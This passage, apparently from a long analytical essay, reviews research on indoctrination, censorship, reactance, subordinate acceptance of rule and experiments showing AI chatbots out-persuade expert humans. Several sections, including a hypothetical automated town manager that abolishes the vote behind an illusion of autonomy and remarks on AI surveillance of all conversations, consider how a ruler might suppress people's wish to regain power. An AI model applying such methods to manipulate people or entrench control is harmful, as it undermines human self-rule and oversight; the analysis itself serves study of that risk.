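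About 4% of all respondents met this definition, but about 10% of those born in the 1930s did. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, people born in that decade were 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed anti-Semites, and their average answer across all seven questions was 0.35 points more hostile. Newspaper opinion pieces shifted their readers' views slightly more, but researchers measured that effect after only a month. These respondents were surveyed more than fifty years after the Nazi regime fell, and German schools and newspapers had spent most of that time condemning what it taught.

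Men born in the 1920s are an exception. Unlike women born in that decade, they were no more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth think the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. In places with more anti-Semitic activity before and during Nazi rule, fewer men of that generation survived to answer the survey. If their explanation is right, the survey understates how many people the regime had won over by 1945.

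The effect also depended on what local people had believed before the Nazis. From 1890 to 1912, some parties in German elections campaigned almost entirely on hostility to Jews. In the third of districts where these parties did worst, just over 2% of respondents were committed anti-Semites about a century later, compared with nearly 8% in the third where they did best. Growing up under the Nazis widened this gap.

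Voigtländer and Voth attribute the anti-Semitism of the generation that grew up under the Nazis to the schools and the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Towns with more radios, cinema seats or party members did not produce more anti-Semites in that generation. But the schools taught the same things everywhere, so no region without Nazi lessons could serve as a comparison. The case for schooling therefore depends on ruling out other explanations, and the war could also have affected the same children.

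Some of the hatred seems to have passed to later generations. Towns where the regime most successfully indoctrinated children also had more anti-Semites among people born after 1945, and even after 1975, than the towns' voting before 1914 would predict. Still, about nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed anti-Semites by this strict definition, though some may have hidden views that had become shameful.

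### Radio under two governments

Radio did affect adults while the Nazis were taking power. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared towns with stronger and weaker signals as control of the stations changed. German radio carried mostly unpolitical programmes, such as music and lectures, until 1929, when the democratic government added news that favoured its own side and kept the Nazis off the air. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of the 18.2% they actually won.

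Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the radio stations. Five weeks later his party won 43.9% of the vote. Without radio, it would have won an estimated 41.0%. By that estimate, broadcasts account for about a quarter of the Nazis' gain since the November 1932 election. During the campaign they also arrested Communist leaders and attacked their opponents' meetings. Effects of this size, 3 or 4 points, are about average for American ballot-measure campaigns.

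Later elections under Hitler don't measure his support, so Adena and colleagues looked at what people did. Where radio reached more people, Germans sent more anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper, and the authorities deported more Jews before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. The effect was strongest in places with a history of anti-Semitism, which the researchers traced as far back as massacres during the Black Death. In places that had a sizeable Jewish community but no such history, radio reduced both the letters and the deportations.

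Such a reversal would be hard to explain if the broadcasts had only told people they could denounce a neighbour without punishment. Some listeners must have changed their minds, and some moved away from the Nazis. This is close to Mercier's view that propaganda works mainly on people who already agree with it, though he gives little weight to its effects on them.

### A new politics textbook in China

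China's government introduced rewritten high school politics textbooks province by province between 2004 and 2010. Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces, some of whom had studied the old books and others the new ones. The college entrance examination tested the new material, so students had good reason to learn it.

Students who had used the new textbooks were more likely to trust officials, to distrust unrestrained markets, and to regard China's political system as democratic. Cantoni and colleagues estimate a persuasion rate of about 20%, meaning that about a fifth of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's preferred view came to hold it. If 40% of students would have held a view anyway, a 20% persuasion rate would raise support to 52%.

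The students knew that the Communist Party controlled the textbooks, and they could find other opinions online, which makes a 20% rate more impressive. But the reform did not change how students from the Han majority saw ethnic minorities. Nor did it make students keener to protect the environment, perhaps because environmental protection seemed to conflict with economic growth. Cantoni and colleagues, who published the study in 2017, described the evidence on behaviour as mixed. All of the students attended an elite university and were only a few years out of school, so how long the change lasts is unknown.

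The government could weaken the motive to regain power without persuading anyone to stop wanting democracy. The new textbooks described village elections and the channels through which citizens could voice opinions, and explained how official decisions reflected the people's will. Of the four parts of the motive, the textbooks affected the recognition that one lacks self-rule, and they may not have changed how much people valued it.

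### East Germans after 1990

Before 1945, East and West Germans were almost indistinguishable in culture and economy, according to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary by the NBER, an American economics research organisation. East Germans then spent more than four decades under a communist government that provided for most of their needs. One might have expected them to emerge hating state intervention, since the West had grown so much richer, or believing that nobody could manage without it.

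Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005; journal version 2007) found in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* that East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and state support than West Germans, even after adjusting for their economic interests. The gap was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. They estimated that the gap would take one to two generations to close.

That estimate now looks optimistic. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 points more likely than West Germans to say that the state should be mainly responsible for financial security in old age, illness and other hardships. The gap narrowed by about 4 to 7 points in the next five years. By 2017, when the same survey repeated the questions, the gap had barely narrowed further except on unemployment benefits. Individuals had almost stopped changing their minds, and the remaining convergence came mostly from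 younger people replacing older ones. At that pace, East and West Germans would take about another century to agree on who should provide for the sick, although a linear projection over such a long period is unreliable.

Parents seem to be part of the reason. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families and the old, wherever the children were born. The differences on the other three questions were too small to distinguish from chance, and the sample had fewer than 900 people.

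The economists Becker, Mergele and Woessmann have since questioned whether the division of Germany is a clean natural experiment. The East already differed from the West before the war, for example in having more industrial workers, and about 3 million people left it before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Those who disliked communism most were presumably more likely to leave. But neither point easily explains why older East Germans, who had lived longer under the regime, differed most from West Germans of the same age.

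East German preferences are stronger evidence for the effects of living under a system than for persuasion. A woman who had relied on state childcare, a state job and a state pension might want them back whether or not her classes on Marxism had persuaded her. Losing her job in the 1990s could have had the same effect. Controlling for local unemployment reduces the gap between East and West Germans but does not remove it.

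### Beijing students and the uncensored internet

China's government blocks many foreign websites, which during the years in question included nine of the world's twenty most popular news sites. Cheap or free software gets around the blocks, and the authorities usually tolerate most of it. Yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for such software. A ruler would need to know whether the rest were afraid, poor, uninterested, or unaware of what they were missing.

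Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, a draft of an article published in 2019, tested this on 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave a randomly chosen group free access to an uncensored internet for 18 months and gave the control group none. For four months, they also encouraged some students in the first group to visit Western news sites. Students earned $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the New York Times, according to a summary of the study by Lantern, which makes software for avoiding censorship.

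Giving students a way around the government's firewall had almost no effect on its own. Nearly half never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked news sites.

Encouragement changed this, and the effect lasted after the payments ended. According to Lantern, students who had taken the quizzes later spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the main foreign news sites than students given only access. That is very little reading, but by the end of the experiment about 23% of the students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were paying for access themselves, at about $4.50 a month.

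The students had also come to trust the foreign sites more. Chen and Yang conclude that most students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, and that fear probably hadn't kept them away, since reading it was just as risky after the quizzes as before.

Because of the reading, students learned about events that Chinese media had left out, became more pessimistic about the economy, trusted the government less and were more likely to want its institutions to change. Chen and Yang ranked everyone on these measures combined. The median student with access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, which is a clear shift but leaves most people near where they began.

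More of the participants planned to leave for graduate school abroad, but they were no more willing to protest. The experiment seems to have strengthened their wish for different institutions without making them more willing to make sacrifices for change, or perhaps without convincing them that change was achievable. Emigrating is a way to get self-rule, or at least better government, without anyone else's cooperation.

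News also travelled poorly between students. If one student read about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure in a simple model of the student population, in which giving free access to many more students would not spread censored news to the rest, but giving everyone both access and encouragement would spread the news. They assumed that the government's response would not change, which is a large assumption because the government would be unlikely to ignore such a shift.

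Censorship of this kind takes little effort to maintain because most people don't look for what is blocked. It could also fail quickly, because their indifference depends on not knowing what they would find. Chen and Yang cite an earlier study which found that after China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got software to reach it and then visited other blocked sites for the first time.

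Yang told the American Economic Association (2019) that people who want to help need to "tell people where to look." In Beijing, researchers outside the censors' control did that, and they could direct students to the New York Times. Under a ruler with no foreign rivals, there might be no such researchers and no such newspaper. In that case, the students' low demand for uncensored news would have lasted, and nobody would have learned that quizzes costing a few dollars could raise it.

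### The kibbutz

Jewish settlers began building communal farms called kibbutzim in Palestine around 1910. The founders wanted to change how people lived together. Members owned property in common, ate in a shared dining hall and got their clothes from a common store. In most kibbutzim, children slept in a children's house with trained carers and spent a few hours each afternoon with their parents. The founders hoped this would free women from housework and make loyalty to the group stronger than loyalty to the family.

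The first members of the kibbutzim chose communal life without a dictator to force them. They believed in it and brought up their own children in it from birth. Yet the pressure to let children sleep at home came largely from mothers, many of whom had been raised in children's houses themselves. The kibbutzim gradually gave way, and by the end of the 1990s none still had children sleep communally. Most also gave up equal pay in the decades after a debt crisis in the 1980s.

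The anthropologist Melford Spiro lived on a kibbutz in the early 1950s and returned in 1975. He first expected human nature to adapt to the new arrangements. But he found that women who had grown up there cared more about family life than their mothers had, and mostly worked in childcare and education. He concluded that motives older than any culture had re-emerged.

Other scholars were not convinced. Kibbutz men had never taken up much of the childcare or laundry, so girls grew up watching women do both. Members were also a small minority in a country where most people lived in families. The kibbutz evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the old desires persisted because they are hard to change or because the reform was incomplete and the surrounding society was conventional. Even so, after half a century of sincere communal upbringing, parents still wanted their children to sleep at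 home.

Raising children communally on kibbutzim may have changed a desire that the founders had not meant to change. The sociologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim and found almost none between members of the same children's group. Many researchers think that growing up together had reduced sexual attraction, though later interviews suggest that some of it remained. The founders would probably have welcomed a few marriages within the groups.

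### The revolutions of 1989

In May 1989, East Germany's government announced that 98.85% of voters had backed its candidates in local elections. Ten months later, in the country's first free election, the renamed ruling party won 16%. Officials had falsified part of the earlier result, but most people had gone to the polling station and cast the approved ballot.

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explains the collapse by preference falsification. He argues that each person has a threshold, the size of public opposition at which joining in becomes less unpleasant than continuing to pretend to support the government. The threshold depends on how much the person dislikes the government, how much they dislike lying, and what they expect to suffer for speaking out.

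In a hypothetical factory of 100 workers, the boldest will protest alone. The second and third will each protest only if two others already are, the fourth needs three others, the fifth needs four, and so on. At first only the boldest protests, and the factory looks loyal. Then the second worker hears that the police have been told not to shoot, and decides that one companion is enough. She joins, which brings out the third worker, who brings out the fourth, until all 100 are protesting, even though only the second worker changed her mind, and only about the risk.

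Events in Leipzig looked much like this. A few thousand people marched there in late September 1989, about 70,000 on 9 October and more than 200,000 two weeks later. By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it fairly clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the governments of eastern Europe.

Kuran's account can explain almost any outcome afterward, since nobody can see thresholds. If the crowds had stayed home, one could say the thresholds were a little higher. He also warns that memories of 1989 are unreliable. Once the old government had fallen, communists now had reason to hide their opinions, and many people must have remembered more private opposition than they had felt. The free election is better evidence than recollections because the ballot was secret.

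In confidential surveys by a youth research institute in Leipzig, about half of East German apprentices said they identified strongly with their state in the mid-1980s, but fewer than a fifth did by late 1988. If those answers were honest, schooling and the youth movement had produced considerable real attachment, which faded within about three years.

### Opinions on policy and the wish for self-rule

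Attitudes lasted when people had acquired them young or lived with them for a long time. Many of the most durable Nazi believers had spent only a few years of childhood under the regime, whereas the East Germans who differed most from West Germans were those who had lived longest under theirs. Indoctrination also lasted where it agreed with what people already believed, as in districts with a long history of hostility to Jews.

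The lack of competing information mattered less than one might expect, since East Germans could read any Western newspaper after 1990 and still wanted a large welfare state. Unlike the prisoners who came home from China, they still lived among neighbours, parents and colleagues who had lived under the same system, so their views kept the social support that Schein thought a new belief needed.

A rival source of information can even help a government. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not get the signal. The political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared the two groups in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) and found that those who could watch were more satisfied with life under the regime. They apparently watched mostly for entertainment, much as the Beijing students with free access to foreign news mostly ignored it.

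Almost all of the lasting effects were on people's views of other groups, of markets or of what the state should do. None of these studies found a population that had stopped caring who governed it, though only a few examined this. People can want a generous pension from the government and still want to choose that government. But not everyone who protested in 1989 was seeking self-rule. In East Germany's 1990 election, the dissidents who had organised much of the protest won about 3% of the vote, and the winners promised quick unification with the richer West Germany.

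The best evidence that a regime can shape how much people value self-rule comes from Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln (2015), who used surveys from 104 countries. They compared people of different ages within the same country and year, and found that those who had lived longer under democracy supported it more. People who have never had self-rule apparently value it somewhat less, which suggests that the wish for it isn't fixed. But the difference is one of degree, and supporting democracy as a system is only part of wanting to rule oneself.

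Ukraine had spent about seventy years under Soviet government when it voted twice on its future in 1991, and nearly all the voters had gone to Soviet schools. In March, about 70% supported keeping a reformed Soviet Union. In December, after a failed coup in Moscow and with Ukraine's own leaders now in favour of independence, more than 90% voted for it.

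## Whether a basic desire, including the desire for power, can be changed

Governments that tried to remake their people mostly changed opinions about policy or other groups, and seldom set out to remove a particular desire. The best-documented attempt to do that is the decades-long effort by religious groups and some therapists to turn gay and bisexual people heterosexual.

### Attempts to change sexual orientation

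In the mid-twentieth century, doctors and psychologists tried to change people's sexual orientation with electric shocks, drugs that caused nausea, and hormones. Most modern attempts use prayer, pastoral counselling or talking therapy, which makes them a test of persuasion. Researchers at Coventry University interviewed 30 people with experience of such attempts for the UK government's *Conversion therapy* (2021). Most of those who had tried to change their orientation had done so voluntarily, often because they feared damnation or losing their church. Many later felt that people with authority over them had steered the choice, and one woman agreed to seek help only after three days locked in her bedroom. These conditions are about as favourable to persuasion as any could be, because the person wants it to succeed and so do their family and friends.

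The Coventry researchers also reviewed 46 studies published between 2000 and mid-2020 and found no robust evidence that attempts to change sexual orientation work. In the largest survey of its kind, one of the 1,019 people who had tried to change their orientation later identified as heterosexual. About 3% reported any change, and some of those changes were in behaviour or in how people thought about their attractions. In 2009 an American Psychological Association task force concluded that some people become skilled at ignoring same-sex attraction and lead outwardly heterosexual lives, though this seemed less common among people who had felt no attraction to the other sex to begin with.

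The few studies that report more success have not held up well. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer published one in 2003, but in 2012 he accepted that he could not tell whether his participants' accounts of change were true. A journal retracted another, from 2018, over its statistics. Several interview studies also describe people's accounts shifting from a honeymoon period to disillusionment. Some people admitted that they had pretended to change because others expected it, a small-scale case of preference falsification.

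The evidence that the attempts fail also has weaknesses. Nobody has run a randomised trial, and one would be hard to justify ethically. Most studies rely on people's memories of trying to change. Those who have given up may remember the effort as worse than it was, and those still trying may remember it as better. Researchers who recruit through gay organisations also get a very different sample from those who recruit through churches.

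Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026), in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination of the Impact of Self-Initiated Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, tried to avoid several of these problems. Their team included conservatives and liberals, and religious and non-religious people, and they registered their method in advance. They surveyed current and former members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church) in 2022 and again in 2024. About three quarters of the sample had tried to change their sexuality. Of the 315 people who answered the relevant questions both times, 43 were still trying when surveyed in 2022 or had stopped within the previous year. Both surveys asked how strongly people were attracted to men and to women, rather than whether they had changed, so hopeful participants had less opportunity to report what they wished were true.

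Over two years, same-sex attraction rose by 0.04 points on a seven-point scale among those who were trying to change it and fell by 0.03 among the rest, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Judging from the spread of the answers, trying is unlikely to have lowered attraction by more than about a fifth of a point on average. Attraction did not fall among those trying to change it even though they had a much stronger wish to be exclusively heterosexual. They averaged 3.7 on a six-point measure of that wish, compared with 2.0 for everyone else.

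But the sample was small, and 43% of the people surveyed in 2022 did not return. Most participants already identified as gay, bisexual or similar, so people who thought they had changed may have been less likely to join. Lefevor and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the few reported changes came soon after people started trying, and their own survey would have missed such early changes.

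Trying to change may do harm, though this is harder to establish. In 2022, people who were trying scored 9.7 on a 27-point depression scale and the others 6.9, and a smaller gap remained two years later. Suicidal thinking did not differ, and depression may have been partly why some of them tried. An analysis of a nationally representative American sample found that people who had been through change efforts had twice the odds of ever having considered suicide. Sullins (2022), in *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, objected that some of this distress came before the efforts, and reported no lasting behavioural harm when he reanalysed the same survey. Meyer and Blosnich (2022), in a commentary of the same title, replied that his corrections were themselves flawed. Both sides relied on people's memories of when things had happened.

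For *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects of Therapy-Assisted Sexual Orientation Change* (2026), Sullins later surveyed 183 people who said their same-sex attraction or behaviour had changed. Since he recruited only people who reported a change, the survey can't show how often attempts succeed.

So at least one deep desire, sexual orientation, seems to resist persuasion even when the person wants to be persuaded. The desire for self-rule might be easier to change. Sexual orientation probably has partly biological origins and rarely seems to depend on what people are taught, whereas people support democracy more the longer they have lived under it. People can also feel attraction without any obstacle, but they may hardly think about governing their own lives until somebody stops them.

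### Resistance to visible pressure

Psychologists call the urge to resist such interference reactance. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* traces the idea to Jack Brehm, who proposed in 1966 that people who see a threat to their freedom feel driven to restore it. A teenager whose parents forbid a friendship may value the friend more as a result.

Researchers usually test whether forceful language provokes reactance, the urge to resist pressure, by giving some people a message with a command, such as "you must stop drinking", and others a milder version. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 146 effects from 33 studies. The correlation between forceful language and reactance was 0.20. In a large group split evenly between the two versions, about 58% of those who read the forceful one and 42% of those who read the mild one would feel more reactance than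 the typical reader. Whether a message stressed the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting made no difference to reactance.

Angry readers were less persuaded, with a correlation of -0.23 between anger and the message's success. Multiplying that by the correlation between forceful language and anger, 0.21, gives about -0.05. This rough estimate suggests that a forceful message loses little of its effect by making people angry. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results broadly fitted Brehm's theory of reactance but varied a great deal between studies, partly with the participants' age and gender. In Brehm's theory, reactance grows with the importance of the freedom at stake, so people might resist the loss of self-rule far more strongly than a leaflet about alcohol. Researchers can't ethically test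 a threat of that size in an experiment.

People can only react against a threat they notice. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that Ma and colleagues tested whether forceful language makes people perceive a threat, which produces reactance and leads them to refuse the advice. If a school leaves a subject out, or a feed never shows it, there may be no threat to perceive. That may be why many Chinese users got round the sudden block on Instagram while the Beijing students ignored long-standing blocks, though the Instagram users also had photographs and friends to get back to.

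A persuader can also lower people's resistance by reminding them that they are free to refuse. Psychologists call this the "but you are free" technique and have tested it with requests such as asking a stranger for bus fare. *The effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* reports an average effect on compliance of 0.44 standard deviations across 52 studies with 28,759 people, and a larger effect when the request was made face to face. This is much bigger than the effect of most campaign messages, although it is easier to persuade someone to give bus fare than to vote for a candidate.

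Reactance protects people better against bullying than against polite persuasion. It also depends on people believing the freedom was theirs. Adults who remember choosing their government could resent losing that choice, but their grandchildren might never have thought of it as theirs.

### Power over others and freedom from them

A manager has power over her staff, and fewer people can tell her what to do. In *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) tested which of these people want when they want power, using nine experimental and correlational studies in Europe, the United States and India. People who experienced power as autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's influence, wanted power more. Experiencing it as influence over others did not predict wanting it.

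Lammers and colleagues also found that gaining autonomy satisfied people's desire for power, while gaining influence over others did not. They concluded that people want power mainly to control their own lives. Earlier experiments had suggested that choice and power can substitute for each other, so that people who lack one want more of the other. *Social and Personal Power* also cites research on couples in which people with more autonomy had less desire to impose on their partners.

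If this is right, a ruler might weaken people's desire for power without arguing against it. Suppose the automated manager of a town abolishes the vote but lets residents choose their own jobs, homes and hours. It asks their opinion on parks and bus routes and usually follows it. Many residents might feel that they run their own lives and have little desire to get the vote back. Since the studies concern how people experience power, a convincing illusion of autonomy might work as well as real autonomy. The residents could keep believing they had the final say until the manager refused to do something they wanted.

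Quieting a desire in this way leaves it intact, just as a glass of water relieves thirst but not the need to drink again. The manager would have to keep giving everyone autonomy, or the appearance of it. The first serious refusal would reveal the residents' position and provoke reactance. But a manager whose aims rarely conflicted with residents' everyday wants might not have to refuse anything important for decades. The residents' contentment would also be hard to interpret, because how much people want something can differ from how much they enjoy it, as it has in trials of chatbots.

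The studies' main limitation is that they concern an individual's position of power, and a person can have plenty of private freedom while belonging to a people that does not govern itself. In 1905, for example, Norwegians had their own constitution and parliament but shared a king with Sweden, which conducted their foreign policy. After a long quarrel over whether Norway could have its own consuls abroad, 368,208 men voted to end the union and 184 voted to keep it. Considerable autonomy at home had not satisfied them. However, a national movement had spent decades telling Norwegians that they were a separate people, and a ruler who controlled what people heard could prevent such a movement.

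### Why subordinate people accept their position

People with little power have often put up with their rulers for generations. The left-wing explanation, which Mercier rejects, is that they have absorbed the ideas of the class above them. This view has Marxist roots and is known as the dominant-ideology thesis. In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner rejected it on historical grounds, arguing that ruling ideas mostly held the rulers together and that medieval peasants took in rather little of them.

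The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji gave the thesis a new basis in 1994 with system justification theory, which proposes that people are motivated to see the social arrangements they depend on as fair, even when those arrangements harm them. One sign would be that members of low-status groups think better of the group above them than of their own. *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups*, a test with 715,721 online participants in 14 nations, reports this pattern at the level of individuals. But the study used the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. Someone who has heard "rich" and "good" together all his life may pair them quickly and still want a higher wage.

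System justification theory predicts that the people worst served by a system will sometimes defend it most. The psychologist Mark Brandt tested this in 2013 with surveys of 151,794 people in the United States and around the world. Low-status people were usually no more likely than high-status people to see the system as legitimate, and often less likely. When they do support it, there may be a simpler reason. Psychologists from the rival tradition of social identity theory argue that people can back a system because they hope their own group will rise within it.

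Some of the theory's experimental evidence is also in doubt. In 2005 Aaron Kay, Jost and a colleague reported that people who felt their society was under threat rated its losers and winners in ways that made unequal outcomes look fairer. They might rate the poor as less intelligent, which seems to explain poverty, or as better looking, which seems to make up for it. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work, in its entry *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*. Kakimoto and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments in Japan and did not find the predicted effects. One failure in another culture doesn't refute the theory, but it is a reason to be wary of similar experiments.

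In a related experiment, *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons told participants about a new restriction, such as a lower speed limit. When the restriction was certain to take effect, people viewed it more favourably and valued the lost freedom less than a control group did. When there was still some chance that it would not happen, they resisted it and valued the freedom more. If this result holds up, convincing people that self-rule is gone for good might also lead them to care less about it. But a speed limit is a very small loss, and nobody followed the participants for years to see whether they came to value the freedom again.

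The political scientist James Scott thought that outsiders mistake the caution of subordinate people for consent. He spent more than a year around 1980 in a rice-growing village in Malaysia, which he described in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Wealthier farmers had begun to hire combine harvesters, and poor families had lost the harvest work they lived on. In front of the rich, the poor were mostly polite. Among themselves they called the rich stingy and mocked them with nicknames. They worked slowly and stole small amounts of rice, and groups of women tried to avoid transplanting for farmers who used the machines. They avoided open confrontation because they still needed the farmers' work and charity.

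In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott generalised from groups such as slaves, serfs and lower castes. He called what people say in front of the powerful the public transcript, and what they say out of their hearing the hidden transcript. He distinguished a thick version of the dominant-ideology thesis, in which subordinate people believe their position is just, from a thin version, in which they merely think it inevitable. He rejected the thick version almost entirely and doubted much of the thin one, because people who had never known another social order still imagined theirs reversed. Folk tales and carnivals, for example, are full of servants who outwit or command their masters.

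Scott's evidence that the villagers felt resentment is persuasive, but his evidence that they wanted self-rule is less so. They wanted work, charity and respect from the rich, and many of their complaints appealed to duties that the rich acknowledged. People can also exaggerate defiance in front of friends, just as they exaggerate loyalty in front of a landlord. A scholar looking for hidden dissent may overlook villagers who are content. Still, surveys like Brandt's can't refute Scott's central point, because a cautious person may give an interviewer the public transcript.

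Scott allowed that people might really come to accept their subordination under certain conditions. One was that they could expect to hold power some day, as junior members of a society ruled by its elders do. The other was that the powerful kept them isolated from one another and under constant watch, so that they had nowhere to develop a hidden transcript. He thought the second condition too extreme for any large society, since slaves could talk in their quarters at night and peasants in their taverns. A ruler with AI systems that could listen to every conversation might come closer to meeting it.

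### Which parts of the motive are exposed

Of the four parts of the motive to regain power, valuing self-rule looks the hardest to remove by persuasion. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from one deep desire that has resisted change and from subordinate people who kept their grievances for generations. Still, experience of democracy seems to strengthen the wish for self-rule, so a population without that experience might come to value self-rule less over several generations, even if persuasion couldn't change any adult's mind.

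People's awareness that they lack self-rule is much more open to influence than their desire for it, because people who think they are already free won't be moved by reactance or a thwarted wish for autonomy. Their belief that they could regain self-rule is also open to influence, and it might matter more than it seems to if people really do value a freedom less once they think it is gone for good. But that belief can return quickly, as it did in eastern Europe in 1989.

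Rulers have most often attacked people's readiness to accept hardship or risk to get what they want, usually through fear. Scott's villagers knew what they had lost and who had taken it, but they mostly went on greeting the landowners politely. A persuader could get a similar result by exaggerating the danger of acting or the number of neighbours who would refuse to help.

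## Experiments with a single persuasive AI conversation

An AI chatbot can answer at once and at length, with facts on almost any subject, while human persuaders need time to think, type or walk between houses. Since about 2024, researchers have run large experiments to test whether this makes chatbots better at changing minds. In most of them, paid volunteers rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a persuader for about ten minutes, and rate the statement again. A control group chats about something unrelated.

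### AI against expert persuaders

The most demanding of these tests is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and surveyed the participants again in September 2026. The revised version covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI model.

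In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for ten British policy proposals in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information. The researchers let the 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, choose the proposals they expected to argue best, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000. Another 87 human persuaders had come through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, earned £140 an hour.

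The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved opinions than that group did.

| Persuaders | People | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

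AI moved opinions by about 13 points. The researchers estimated an effect for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, and none did better than the AI average. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans. Some people near the midpoint of a scale will cross it just from answering twice, so not all of these were real conversions, but that would affect every group.

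The coaching tool let 43 of the debaters argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which is not distinguishable from zero.

The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write shorter messages and reply more slowly. Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds and write about 50 words, the difference from the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval -1.7 to 1.6). The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

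In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with either a canvasser or Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, and its donors also gave more.

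These canvassers were typing to strangers. They might have done better face to face, where people could hear their voices and see their expressions, though Hackenburg and his colleagues cite earlier work in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The results show only that AI is more persuasive in written conversations with strangers.

### The number of claims

The researchers attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. This count would include "this proposal would cost £2 billion a year" but not "this proposal is unfair". The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12.

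Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Averaging by group removes most of the differences between individuals, so this figure is of little use for predicting how any one person would respond. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, it made no detectable difference whether the persuader was a human or an AI model. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and lowered their enjoyment and sense of being understood by about half as much.

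The AI's persuasive effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims it makes, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much as going from 20 to 40. The AI gained 4.2 points by going from 12 claims to 37, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling.

An earlier project by much of the same team had suggested this explanation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain, with a combined sample of 76,977, that covered 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Telling them to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 extra points.

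AI models instructed to use deep canvassing, a method that had lastingly reduced prejudice in door-to-door conversations in the United States, were less persuasive than models given the simple instruction. This does not show that the method fails, because it depends partly on canvassers telling true stories about their own lives, which an AI model cannot do. But the human persuaders in the contest with AI did no better when they relied on stories, shared values and careful listening than when they relied on facts.

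In the levers experiments, models trained with ten times as much computing were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training mattered more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and had it choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of leading commercial models.

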